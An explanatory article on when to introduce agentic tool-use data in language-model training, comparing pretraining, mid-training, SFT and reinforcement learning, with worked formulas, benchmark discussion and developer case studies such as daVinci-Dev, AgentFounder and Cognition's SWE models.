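# Agentic Tasks in Language-Model Pretraining

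## How a language model is trained to act as an agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It generates text one token at a time, with each new token added to its input. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called the scaffold or harness, gives it tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a real computer or website and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command. Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, works this way, as does OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. A coding agent may repeat this loop dozens of times to fix one bug.

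Developers have usually taught models to act as agents near the end of training. They first trained a model on huge amounts of ordinary text (web pages, books, code), very little of which shows anyone using a tool step by step, and only later showed it what a tool call looks like. Since 2025, several groups have introduced agentic data, meaning text that shows or describes multi-step tool use, while the model is still learning to predict text in general. At least one researcher has used it from the start of training. People disagree about whether training on agentic data early achieves anything that good late training would not, and the disagreement depends partly on which groups trained on what data, and at what stage.

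### The stages and what each one optimises

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest, running to trillions of tokens of broad text and code. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights, written $\theta$, so that the model gives more probability to whichever token really came next. For a text of $N$ tokens the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

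where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss would be zero only for a model that was certain and right every time. As a sum, it grows with the length of the text, so comparisons need the average per token. Researchers often report the exponential of that average, the perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta)}{N}\right)$$

A model that gave every true next token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely options. On a fixed text and tokeniser, perplexity and loss always rise and fall together, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats them as one measure. Both depend on how the tokeniser splits the text, a problem that bits per byte avoids by counting bytes instead of tokens.

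Mid-training keeps this loss but changes the data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a mix of good general text, question-and-answer pairs, instructions, mathematics and code, usually introduced while the learning rate (the size of each weight update) is falling. The general text keeps the model from forgetting what it has already learned. The developers of Llama 3, for instance, gave new datasets 30% of the weight and their usual pretraining mix the other 70%. The model before any post-training is called the base model.

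Post-training normally has two parts. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on demonstrations of the wanted behaviour. For an agent, these are records of successful attempts. *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that, for agents, pretraining and SFT both maximise the likelihood of the training text but differ in their data and purpose.

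Mid-training and SFT also differ in the amount of data, the number of passes over it, and the learning rate. In *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which trains coding agents from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, mid-training makes one pass over as many as 73.1 billion tokens at a peak learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$. SFT makes five passes over a much smaller set, 0.7 billion tokens in the stronger version, at $1 \times 10^{-5}$.

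Reinforcement learning (RL) does change the objective, because there is no longer a text to copy. The model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and training pushes up the expected total reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T \,\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for what the model did at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training tasks and the model's attempts at them. In coding tasks, the reward often comes only at the end, and is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

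### One bug fix, written out

*daVinci-Dev* defines a software task as a triple $(\mathcal{R}, q, \mathcal{E})$: a repository of code, a description of the problem in plain language, and an evaluation oracle, typically a suite of tests. At each step the agent picks an action and the environment returns an observation:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid h_{t-1}, q), \qquad o_t \sim \mathrm{Obs}(a_t, \mathcal{R})$$

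The history $h_{t-1}$ is the list of all earlier pairs of action and observation. The policy $\pi_\theta$ sounds grander than it is. It is the language model, sampled until it has written a complete tool call. The full record is the trajectory,

$$\tau = \left(q, \mathcal{R}, \{(a_i, o_i)\}_{i=1}^{T}, y\right)$$

with $y$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The table uses an invented example in which a small online shop's price parser fails on commas. The last column relates to loss masking, which is explained below the table.

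| Part | Text | Written by | Counts in SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ | `parse_price("1,200")` raises a ValueError | user | no |
| $a_1$ | `grep -rnA1 "def parse_price" shop/` | model | yes |
| $o_1$ | `money.py`, line 14: `def parse_price(s):`, line 15: `return float(s)` | environment | no |
| $a_2$ | Change line 15 to `return int(s.replace(",", ""))` | model | yes |
| $o_2$ | File updated | environment | no |
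| $a_3$ | `pytest tests/test_money.py` | model | yes |
| $o_3$ | 1 passed, 1 failed: invalid literal for int(): '9.50' | environment | no |
| $a_4$ | Prices can have decimals, so `int` is wrong. Change line 15 to `return float(s.replace(",", ""))` | model | yes |
| $o_4$ | File updated | environment | no |
| $a_5$ | `pytest tests/test_money.py` | model | yes |
| $o_5$ | 2 passed | environment | no |

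The remark that opens $a_4$ is a plan, which the model writes just as it writes the command after it. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions for base models, uses trajectories in the same form, with plan, action and feedback in turn.

Actions $a_3$ and $a_5$ are the same command but get different replies because the file changed in between. The formula with a fixed $\mathcal{R}$ doesn't show this change. Yao and colleagues include it by writing $s_{t+1} = \delta(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. Each action moves the environment into a new state, and the next reply depends on that state.

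As training data, a merged change on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, would show line 15 before and after the repair. It would omit the search that found the line, the mistake with `int`, and the failed test that exposed the mistake. *daVinci-Dev* identifies this gap between finished code and the process of writing it as the central problem in teaching agency before post-training.

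The outcome $y$ is also separate from $o_5$. The agent ran the tests it could find, but $\mathcal{E}$ may include others that it has no access to, so $y$ can still be 0 after "2 passed".

### Which tokens count towards the loss

For training, the whole trajectory becomes one long string of tokens, and the plain next-token loss makes no distinction between what the agent wrote and what came back from the machine. Leaving aside the tokens of $q$, it splits into two sums:

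$$-\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, h_{i-1}) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(o_i \mid q, h_{i-1}, a_i)$$

The first sum trains the model to act as the recorded agent did. The second trains it to predict the environment's responses, such as what `grep` will print, or which test will fail and with what message.

A loss mask switches off the second sum. It gives every token a number $m_t$, either 0 or 1, and averages over the ones:

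$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Masked tokens stay in the context. The model still conditions on the error message in $o_3$ when it predicts $a_4$, but its predictions of the message's tokens don't count toward the loss.

*daVinci-Dev* uses no mask in mid-training and masks user and tool tokens in SFT, which gives the pattern in the table. RL has much the same effect because its update applies to the tokens the model sampled.

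Masking tool output matters because that output includes whole files and long test logs, and can easily contain more text than the commands. Without a mask, much of the training may go toward predicting text that the agent will never have to write. This may be wasteful, or it may be useful, since a model that can predict a test failure has some chance of avoiding it. Comparing the two *daVinci-Dev* recipes can't isolate the effect of masking, because they also differ in dataset, learning rate and number of passes.

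Training without a mask doesn't filter out bad actions either. Of the roughly 74,000 trajectories that the project recorded in working environments for mid-training, about 55,500 ended with failing tests, and the model is trained to predict the agent's mistakes in them as well as its good actions. The recipe includes each passing trajectory three times, which makes the two groups about equal in number. For SFT, the project kept only passing trajectories.

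### What "pretraining" covers, and where agentic data can go

Qin and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "pre-training" for all the stages before post-training. This is reasonable for a benchmark, because the number of stages used to train a base model hardly matters when testing it. In arguments about training, though, this usage can lead readers to mistake a finding about the last hundred billion tokens for one about the first trillion.

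Most work called agentic pretraining concerns the last tokens of pretraining. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, starts with finished base models of the Qwen3 family. It trains them on about 200 billion tokens of agent data and reasoning text in 32,000-token windows, then on 100 billion more tokens of selected agent data in 128,000-token windows. The team calls this agentic continual pretraining and uses it to build AgentFounder, a web-research agent. *daVinci-Dev* trains finished Qwen2.5 models in a similar way, with fewer tokens, and calls this mid-training.

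Attempts to distinguish mid-training from continued pretraining have had limited success. Tu and colleagues describe mid-training as a deliberate stage in building a model that keeps a share of the original data and continues from the original learning rate, while continued pretraining adds domain data without these precautions. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, puts more weight on who does the training. Continued pretraining often starts from another group's finished model, while mid-training is part of the original developer's plan, though Wolfe grants that the boundary is blurry. By either test, *daVinci-Dev* looks more like continued pretraining, despite its title. It starts from another group's model, warms up the learning rate again, and lists no general text in its data mix. It is simplest to use "mid-training" for any smaller next-token stage between pretraining and post-training,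 whoever runs it, and to treat agentic continual pretraining as one form.

Agentic data can then enter at three points before post-training. The earliest is the start of pretraining. In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained models from random weights on agent sessions alone, with no stronger model to learn from. Training was a single pass through 1,756,559 sessions, mostly coding, which came to about 63 to 65 billion tokens depending on the tokeniser. The smallest model, with 22.8 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables, fixed 3 of 91 real software bugs, and one with 905 million fixed 34.

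Those 91 are an easier subset, chosen because at least three earlier small models had solved each of them, so the scores can't be compared with results on a full benchmark. But they show that a model can learn to use a scaffold without ordinary pretraining. A large developer would more likely mix some trajectories into trillions of tokens of ordinary text from the start, and an experiment on trajectories alone provides little evidence of how that would turn out.

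The second point is late in pretraining, when the developer changes the data mix for the final stretch of the original run. Wolfe describes researchers who tested which sources help by rerunning only the last 10–20% of a pretraining run with different mixtures, and who got substantial gains from tuning the mix. Tu and colleagues likewise report that good data works well when it is introduced as the learning rate decays, and that for mathematics and code this works better than leaving everything to post-training. Neither finding is specific to agent trajectories. The distinction between this point and the next is partly a matter of naming, since the developers of OLMo 2, an open model, call a phase of this kind "mid-training".

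Mid-training itself is the third point, and most of the published evidence comes from this stage. AgentFounder and *daVinci-Dev* both fall here, and Su and colleagues note that GLM-4.5, another open model, was also trained on synthetic agent trajectories during mid-training. Cost explains much of this pattern, because a group that could never afford a pretraining run can download a base model and train it on another hundred billion tokens. Such an experiment can show whether agentic data helps a model that already has its general knowledge, but not whether the same data would have helped more or less if the developer had spread it through the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

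### The benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, screened by engineers, in which the agent must change the code so that tests it cannot see will pass. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it, partly because every frontier model it probed could reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). This indicates contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in training data. Both *daVinci-Dev* and Chai took steps to remove SWE-bench Verified material from their own training sets, but a project that starts from a downloaded base model inherits any contamination from that model's original training data.

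OpenAI's BrowseComp contains questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. GAIA tests general assistants with practical questions that are fairly simple for a person but require several steps of searching, reading files or using other tools.

Terminal-Bench tests models on tasks at a computer's command line. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, each task consists of an instruction, a self-contained computing environment and a test script, and each score applies to a model and its scaffold together, because the scaffold alone can change the result. Terminal-Bench 3.0 launched with 74 new tasks, of which the best model-scaffold pairings passed about 34%, so its scores can't be compared with those from earlier versions.

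## The case for agentic tasks before post-training

Su and colleagues attribute the weakness of open-source research agents to their base models. A general base model has seen little tool use, so post-training must teach it to search, read and plan while also aligning its behaviour with expert demonstrations, which they call agentic alignment. They argue that these two tasks conflict when a model learns both at once. An earlier stage of agentic training would teach the skills, so post-training would only need to align the model.

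According to the AgentFounder paper, SFT needs complete, high-quality trajectories, but a research agent has far too many possible moves for any set of trajectories to cover. Long tasks also rarely have one clearly correct path. A model post-trained on a limited set of paths tends to repeat them and doesn't learn to choose between alternatives. AgentFounder's mid-training data therefore includes several possible next steps at the same point in a task.

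Their evidence is a gap in scores on BrowseComp, where OpenAI's Deep Research reached 51.5% and three open models scored between 12% and 30%. That gap has many possible causes, since the systems differ in much more than their base models. One of the three open models, GLM-4.5, was even trained on agent trajectories during mid-training.

An optimisation conflict also has a precise meaning, which benchmark scores can't establish. Suppose the post-training loss were the sum of a capability loss and an alignment loss, with gradients $g_c$ and $g_a$. A small update of size $\eta$ would change the capability loss by about

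$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_c \approx -\eta\left(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 + g_c\cdot g_a\right)$$

If $g_c \cdot g_a$ is negative, the alignment gradient slows the learning of capability, and if it is negative enough, capability gets worse. Researchers could look for this by comparing the gradients from varied tool-use data with those from expert demonstrations. But SFT has one next-token loss over one set of trajectories, not a separate loss for each goal, and the problem may simply be that the set is too small to teach an unfamiliar skill. AgentFounder's 39.9% on BrowseComp fits either explanation. If the problem is too little data, a much larger SFT stage might do as well as mid-training.

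### What finished code leaves out

*daVinci-Dev* argues that mid-training can draw on more data than post-training. Finished code doesn't show the searching, testing and revising behind it, and post-training can teach those steps only where someone can run the code. Many repositories never become working environments because their setup instructions are unclear or they need hardware such as GPUs. Developers then usually keep only successful trajectories, and agents solve only a small subset of the issues, so most of the remaining environments contribute no training data either. Mid-training can use code changes without running them, and the project's Python data alone covers about 740,000 repositories.

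*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an open agent model built on Alibaba's Qwen3. ROME's developers gathered about 60,000 candidate tasks for RL and kept only about 2,000 after filtering for moderate difficulty and reliable tests.

However, the supply of environments has grown. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes an open model for command-line work, reports building more than one million tasks with runnable environments. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops language models, trains across more than 10,000 environments, according to its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026). *IQuest-Q1* still describes suitable trajectories as scarce and concentrated in a limited set of tasks. But IQuest's developers used their environments to record trajectories for mid-training, and a developer with that many could also use them for RL. A shortage of environments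 is therefore a weaker reason for moving agentic data earlier than it was when *daVinci-Dev* appeared.

The claim that ordinary text doesn't show the process also needs qualifying. Meituan's team agrees that records of tool use are extremely rare in ordinary text, but says it has many tutorials, instructions and worked solutions, which the team rewrites as tool-use trajectories. On this account, a base model has already been trained on plenty of text about how people do things, and mainly lacks the format of calls and replies. Learning a format might take much less training than learning a skill, so late training might be enough.

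A record of the process may also not be the best thing to train on. Most of the *daVinci-Dev* corpus consists of workflows reconstructed from finished changes, so the "relevant files" in them are the files the programmer went on to edit. These workflows present the steps in a sensible order but include no searches that go to the wrong place. *TrajLong* (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), turns trajectories into long-context exercises in which the model must find evidence, combine it or keep track of a changing state. In controlled comparisons, these exercises worked better in mid-training than raw or masked trajectories.

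Supporters of early training disagree about whether to teach the parts of the job separately. *daVinci-Dev* objects to doing so because an agent has to coordinate them. ROME's developers use their first 500 billion tokens largely to teach finding the faulty file, repairing the code, and writing the test as separate tasks. Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee AI, offers a reason to expect this to work. In his talk *The Base Model is Dead* (Singh, 2026), he cites research suggesting that a base model needs exposure to component skills, which RL can then combine if the tasks are hard enough.

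### The cold start in reinforcement learning

In RL, a model learns from its own attempts, so some of them have to succeed. Meituan's team says it put agentic data into mid-training because a model unfamiliar with tool use explores inefficiently, and large-scale RL on such a model is often unstable.

Simple arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Many developers use a form of RL called group relative policy optimisation, in which the model attempts each task $G$ times. Training then compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

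$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The result $\hat{A}_i$, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If all attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^G$. For 16 attempts, the probability is about 85% when the model solves the task 1% of the time, and about 3% when it solves the task 20% of the time.

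Group sizes vary in practice. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, uses groups of 32 attempts for its reasoning stage. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of 8.

| Success rate per attempt | All 8 fail | All 16 fail | All 32 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | 0.08% |

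The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that the reward is all or nothing, and that training uses only differences within a group. Partial credit, such as for passing three tests out of ten, would make failed attempts differ and restore some of the signal. The calculation also assumes the same success rate on every task. An average of 1% could instead come from a model that solves 5% of its tasks 20% of the time and never solves the rest. About 95% of groups would then fail completely, but the solvable tasks would be good training material, and RL could begin with them. ROME's developers similarly select tasks by pass rate.

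RL is still possible even at a uniform 1% success rate, but it is inefficient. About one group in seven contains a success, so getting each useful group takes roughly six and a half times as many attempts as it would at a 20% success rate. The extra attempts are a serious burden for agents, because each one can take minutes. *Let It Flow* cites estimates that generating attempts accounts for roughly 70% of the overhead of RL post-training.

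Meituan reports a closely related measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a single task it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so pass@16 is the share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success to learn from. Meituan compared its old mid-training recipe with one that added agentic data, and the new recipe gave higher pass@k on τ²-Bench, a test of tool use in conversation with a simulated customer. Pass@k is a good measure of readiness for RL, but the comparison is between two mid-training recipes, so it doesn't show whether SFT could have produced the same improvement.

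The argument also has theoretical support. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability a pretrained model gives to high-quality responses, and finds that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for post-training to succeed. It also finds that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage without directly optimizing for it. This supports the idea that RL needs a prepared model, but it is weaker evidence about when to prepare it, because the result holds for maximum-likelihood training in general, which includes SFT.

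The main weakness of the cold-start argument is that it only shows that a model should see demonstrations before RL, and SFT, the first part of post-training, already provides them. *GLM-4.5* (2025) uses the term "cold start" for this step, in which a small SFT set gives each specialised model basic reasoning and tool use before its RL. Meituan also lists cold-start data among its preparations for RL, in addition to agentic mid-training. To argue that demonstrations should come before post-training, supporters need a further claim, such as Su and colleagues' view that SFT data is too narrow.

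Developers can also get a training signal from failed attempts. In on-policy distillation, the model attempts a task and a teacher model grades every token it wrote. *GLM-5* replaces the advantage with

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the task and $y_t$ the token at position $t$. This is positive when the teacher would have been more likely than the student to write that token, whether or not the attempt succeeded. NVIDIA, the chip maker, trained more than ten specialised teachers to use in this way for a model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Somebody still has to train the teachers, so distillation passes the cold-start problem on to them.

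Singh adds an argument specific to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps use of the experts roughly even. If a new kind of text first appears in post-training, the model may send most of it to a handful of experts, and the developer then has to rebalance them late in training. Singh prefers to introduce the data early so that the model learns stable representations of it. Singh's example is MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model trained without synthetic data. By Singh's account, its developers dealt with such an imbalance by raising the penalty, so late repair seems possible.

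### Chowdhery on planning and error recovery

Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led pretraining for Google's PaLM model and now works at the start-up Reflection AI, wants to change more than the training data. According to the summary of the TWIML AI podcast episode *Rethinking Pre-Training for Agentic AI with Aakanksha Chowdhery* (2025), next-token prediction has limits for multi-step work, and developers must change the attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones), the loss and the training data to get long-form reasoning and planning. Chowdhery wants the data to include trajectories and considers scale essential for discovering abilities such as error recovery.

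*Why The Next Leap In AI Won't Come From Bigger Models*, a February 2026 interview with Chowdhery in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, credits post-training and RL with the next advance in its headline and introduction. Chowdhery agrees that scaling RL is increasingly important as systems become more agentic. This is compatible with the case for earlier agentic training, since a developer can want both a better base model and more RL, but the interview supports early agentic data less than the podcast title might suggest. Chowdhery explains that agents get stuck in loops because the same context keeps producing the same likely action. To escape, an agent must be aware of other actions and receive feedback showing that it isn't making progress. Recorded trajectories could teach a model what such feedback looks like, but they contain no feedback on the model's own mistakes.

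Chowdhery's complaint about the loss is that it gives a model no incentive to think ahead. This is only partly right. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \log p_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_N)$$

so a model that minimises next-token loss is fitting whole texts. If a recorded agent opens a file at step 3 because it will need the contents at step 9, a model that anticipates step 9 will predict step 3 better. The incentive to plan therefore depends on whether the text contains planning, which is an argument for trajectories and against the need for a new loss. The loss does lack any preference for plans that work, and RL supplies one.

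Some developers have already changed the loss. IQuest-Q1 has extra layers that predict further tokens during pretraining, and its developers expect this to improve what the main network learns. Predicting a few tokens ahead is still far from weighing the consequences of an action. On attention, Chowdhery observes that long-context tests mostly measure whether a model can find a planted fact, while following a character's behaviour across several chapters remains hard for current architectures. This is a fair description of a failure, but Chowdhery gives no comparison in the interview to show that a different attention mechanism would fix it.

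### Developers that train this way

Several developers now include agentic data before post-training, nearly all of them in mid-training. NVIDIA is a partial exception because it puts SFT-style data in pretraining itself.

| Model | What enters before post-training | Stage and tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | Synthetic agent trajectories | Last 100 billion tokens of mid-training, shared with long documents; about 23 trillion in all |
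| GLM-5 | Synthetic agent trajectories, with more in later stages | Mid-training of 1 trillion, 500 billion and 50 billion tokens; 28.5 trillion in all |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | A "moderate" amount of agentic data | Mid-training of 500 billion and 40 billion tokens |
| ROME | Code tasks, then agent trajectories | About 500 billion and 300 billion tokens, on top of a finished Qwen3 model |
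| IQuest-Q1 | Agent trajectories, with natural text and question-answer pairs | Mid-training; 29 trillion tokens for pretraining and mid-training together |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT-style code, science and general data | Pretraining of 20 trillion tokens, in phases of 15 trillion and 5 trillion |

These totals are a poor guide to how much agentic data the models saw. The stage sizes in *GLM-4.5* imply that trajectories made up at most about 0.4% of the model's tokens before post-training. IQuest's developers give no separate figure for trajectories. ROME's second stage used about 300 billion tokens of trajectories, but the data section of *Let It Flow* lists only 30 billion tokens of task and trajectory records. Repeated passes or additional sources might explain the difference.

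Agentic data may go into mid-training partly because that is the first stage with sequences long enough to hold it. Zhipu pretrained GLM-4.5 on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which a few opened files would fill, and added trajectories when it extended the window to 128,000. Singh expects agentic data to move earlier as pretraining adopts longer contexts.

Singh uses Nemotron 3 Ultra as an example of post-training data moving into pretraining, and NVIDIA's report confirms that the pretraining corpus includes synthetic SFT-style data for code, for science and related subjects, and for general use. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on a smaller model in the same family, adds that this part of the mix contains datasets focused on reasoning. Neither report lists a category for agent trajectories in the mix, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* places its agent-focused training in post-training. The model is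 therefore a precedent for including worked answers in pretraining, but not for including tool use.

NVIDIA's justification is a study by Akter and colleagues, one of the few to vary the data from the start of pretraining. They trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline was trained only on general text, mathematics and code, while a fifth of the mix for the other models was reasoning data in question-and-answer form. All the models then went through SFT on reasoning examples, followed by RL. The models with early reasoning data ended up 19% ahead of the baseline on expert-level benchmarks, and giving the baseline more SFT did not close the gap.

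This is direct evidence against the view that late training can always make up for what pretraining left out. It doesn't fully separate timing from quantity, though. A fifth of 1 trillion tokens is 200 billion, more than one pass over the 4.8 million SFT examples could provide even if each filled the 32,000-token window. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, code and instruction following, but none test the model's use of tools. Whether the result carries over to agents depends on how closely tool use resembles reasoning, which training text can show in full without responses from an environment.

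## The case for leaving agentic tasks to post-training

In tool use, unlike in written reasoning, the environment responds to what the model has just done. Most of the case for leaving agentic tasks to post-training follows from this difference. Next-token training on trajectories, at any stage, teaches a model to continue a record of someone else's actions, whereas RL updates the model based on the results of its own actions. On this view, developers should pretrain on broad human text and code, and focus their agentic work on environments where the model can practise.

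Labs increasingly have the compute to teach agentic tasks in post-training. Singh, citing an interview with the head of Xiaomi's MiMo lab, reports that the lab's final model used roughly as much compute for post-training as for pretraining.

### Errors off the demonstrated path

A model that copies recorded agents learns what to do in the situations those agents reached. When it makes a mistake that none of them made, it ends up in a situation the data doesn't cover, and its next action is more likely to be wrong too, a problem called compounding error.

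Suppose the model leaves the demonstrated path with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and never finds its way back. Over a task of $T$ steps, the expected number of steps off the path is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \quad \text{for small } \varepsilon T$$

If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and never recovers, it loses an average of about 11 steps in a 50-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task. Halving the error rate would reduce the loss in the 50-step task to about 6 steps. Recovering from each mistake within one step would reduce it to half a step, so learning to recover helps far more here than copying a little more accurately.

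Recordings of imperfect agents do show recoveries from mistakes, such as the failed `int` repair in the price-parser example. But the model in training will make different mistakes from the recorded agent's. An older algorithm called DAgger deals with this by asking an expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. On-policy distillation works on the same principle, with a teacher model as the expert. RL needs no expert, because the reward applies in any situation the model reaches.

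### Actions mistaken for evidence

More data reduces compounding error, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes another fault in imitation that no amount of recorded data removes. It arises when the expert in the recordings knew something that the model can't observe. The expert's actions then carry information about the hidden fact, and a good predictor learns to infer the fact from them. When the model chooses its own actions, it draws the same inference from them, even though they carry no such information.

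The simplest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so every box opened in the recordings contains a prize. A model that imitates the expert without knowing where the prize is picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it contains the prize, although the true chance is one half.

A second example shows how the fault can make an agent repeat itself. A gambling machine has five arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Write $\theta$ for the best arm, $a$ for the arm pulled and $o$ for the result. A model that treats its own pull like one of the expert's updates its belief as follows:

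$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The correct update drops the middle factor, because the model chose its arm without knowing $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues mark such an action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. By the first rule, arm 3 gets a weight of $0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.03$, and every other arm gets $0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.015$. The failure has made arm 3 look twice as likely to be the best as any rival. By the second rule the weights are 0.05 and 0.15, so arm 3 looks a third as likely. Further failures widen the difference:

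| Failed pulls of arm 3 in a row | Belief that arm 3 is best, pulls treated as the expert's | Belief that arm 3 is best, pulls treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls for each rule. Under the first rule, the agent settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of those it pulled that arm 19 times for five rewards. Under the second, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. This failure under the first rule may be one source of the loops that Chowdhery describes.

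How badly this affects a coding agent depends on what the recorded agent knew. Workflows reconstructed from finished changes, like most of the *daVinci-Dev* corpus, resemble the box example. Their "agent" opens the right file because a programmer had already found the bug, so a model trained on them may learn to assume that whatever file it opens contains the bug. Trajectories recorded from another model that began with only the bug report are safer, although a stronger teacher may still know things about a library that the student doesn't. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when observations reveal the hidden fact, which they often do in coding because the agent can usually read the file and run the tests.

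Recordings alone can't fix the fault where it does occur. Once the model picks an action that differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows how the environment would respond or what the expert would do next. RL supplies the environment's response. But SFT on recordings has the same weakness as mid-training on them, so this argument supports practice over imitation but doesn't determine when imitation should happen. A developer who trains on recordings early and runs RL later also gets the correction.

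### The "post-training ceiling"

If practice teaches an agent what recordings can't, more RL should keep improving it for a long time. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio et al., 2026) disputes the post-training ceiling, the idea that these gains run out early. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained SWE-1.7 by RL from Kimi K2.7, an open model from Moonshot AI. The model's score on FrontierCode, Cognition's own test of whether code is good enough to merge, rose by about 12 points.

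Much of their work went into preventing entropy collapse, in which a model stops exploring and its reward levels off within a few hundred steps. One cause lies in the update rule. Suppose three tokens have probabilities $p_1 > p_2 \gg p_3$, and the model happens to sample the unlikely third token. The update to the three scores behind those probabilities is proportional to

$$\hat{A}\,\left(-p_1,\; -p_2,\; p_1+p_2\right)$$

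If the attempt fails, the advantage $\hat{A}$ is negative, so the third token's score falls and the other two rise, with the more likely one rising more. Penalising a rare mistake therefore makes the model's most likely token even more likely. Pan and colleagues reduce this effect with top-p sampling, which excludes very unlikely tokens. They also filter out tasks from which the model would learn little, and train it to summarise its progress so that it can work past the limit of its context window.

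However, Kimi K2.7 had already been through extensive RL, as Pan and colleagues say. SWE-1.7 therefore shows that a capable agent can still improve, but not how far RL would take a base model that had never used a tool.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports the next attempt, which started from the larger Kimi K3, also after extensive RL for agentic coding. The gains were smaller:

| Model and starting point | Benchmark | Before Cognition's RL | After |
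|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7, from Kimi K2.7 | FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| | SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| SWE-2, from Kimi K3 | FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% |

Some of SWE-2's skill also failed to carry over to harder tasks. When Cognition released a tougher version of its benchmark, SWE-2's score fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, the largest drop among the six models compared in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

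Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), from late November, describes another model trained from Kimi K3 by RL alone. SWE-2.1 scores 41.3% on Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, up from 24.1% for SWE-2. It also scores 50.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, up from 24.2%, although Moonshot's updated Kimi K3.1 is still ahead there at 59.7%. Since both SWE models started from Kimi K3, SWE-2 was limited by its RL rather than by their shared starting point.

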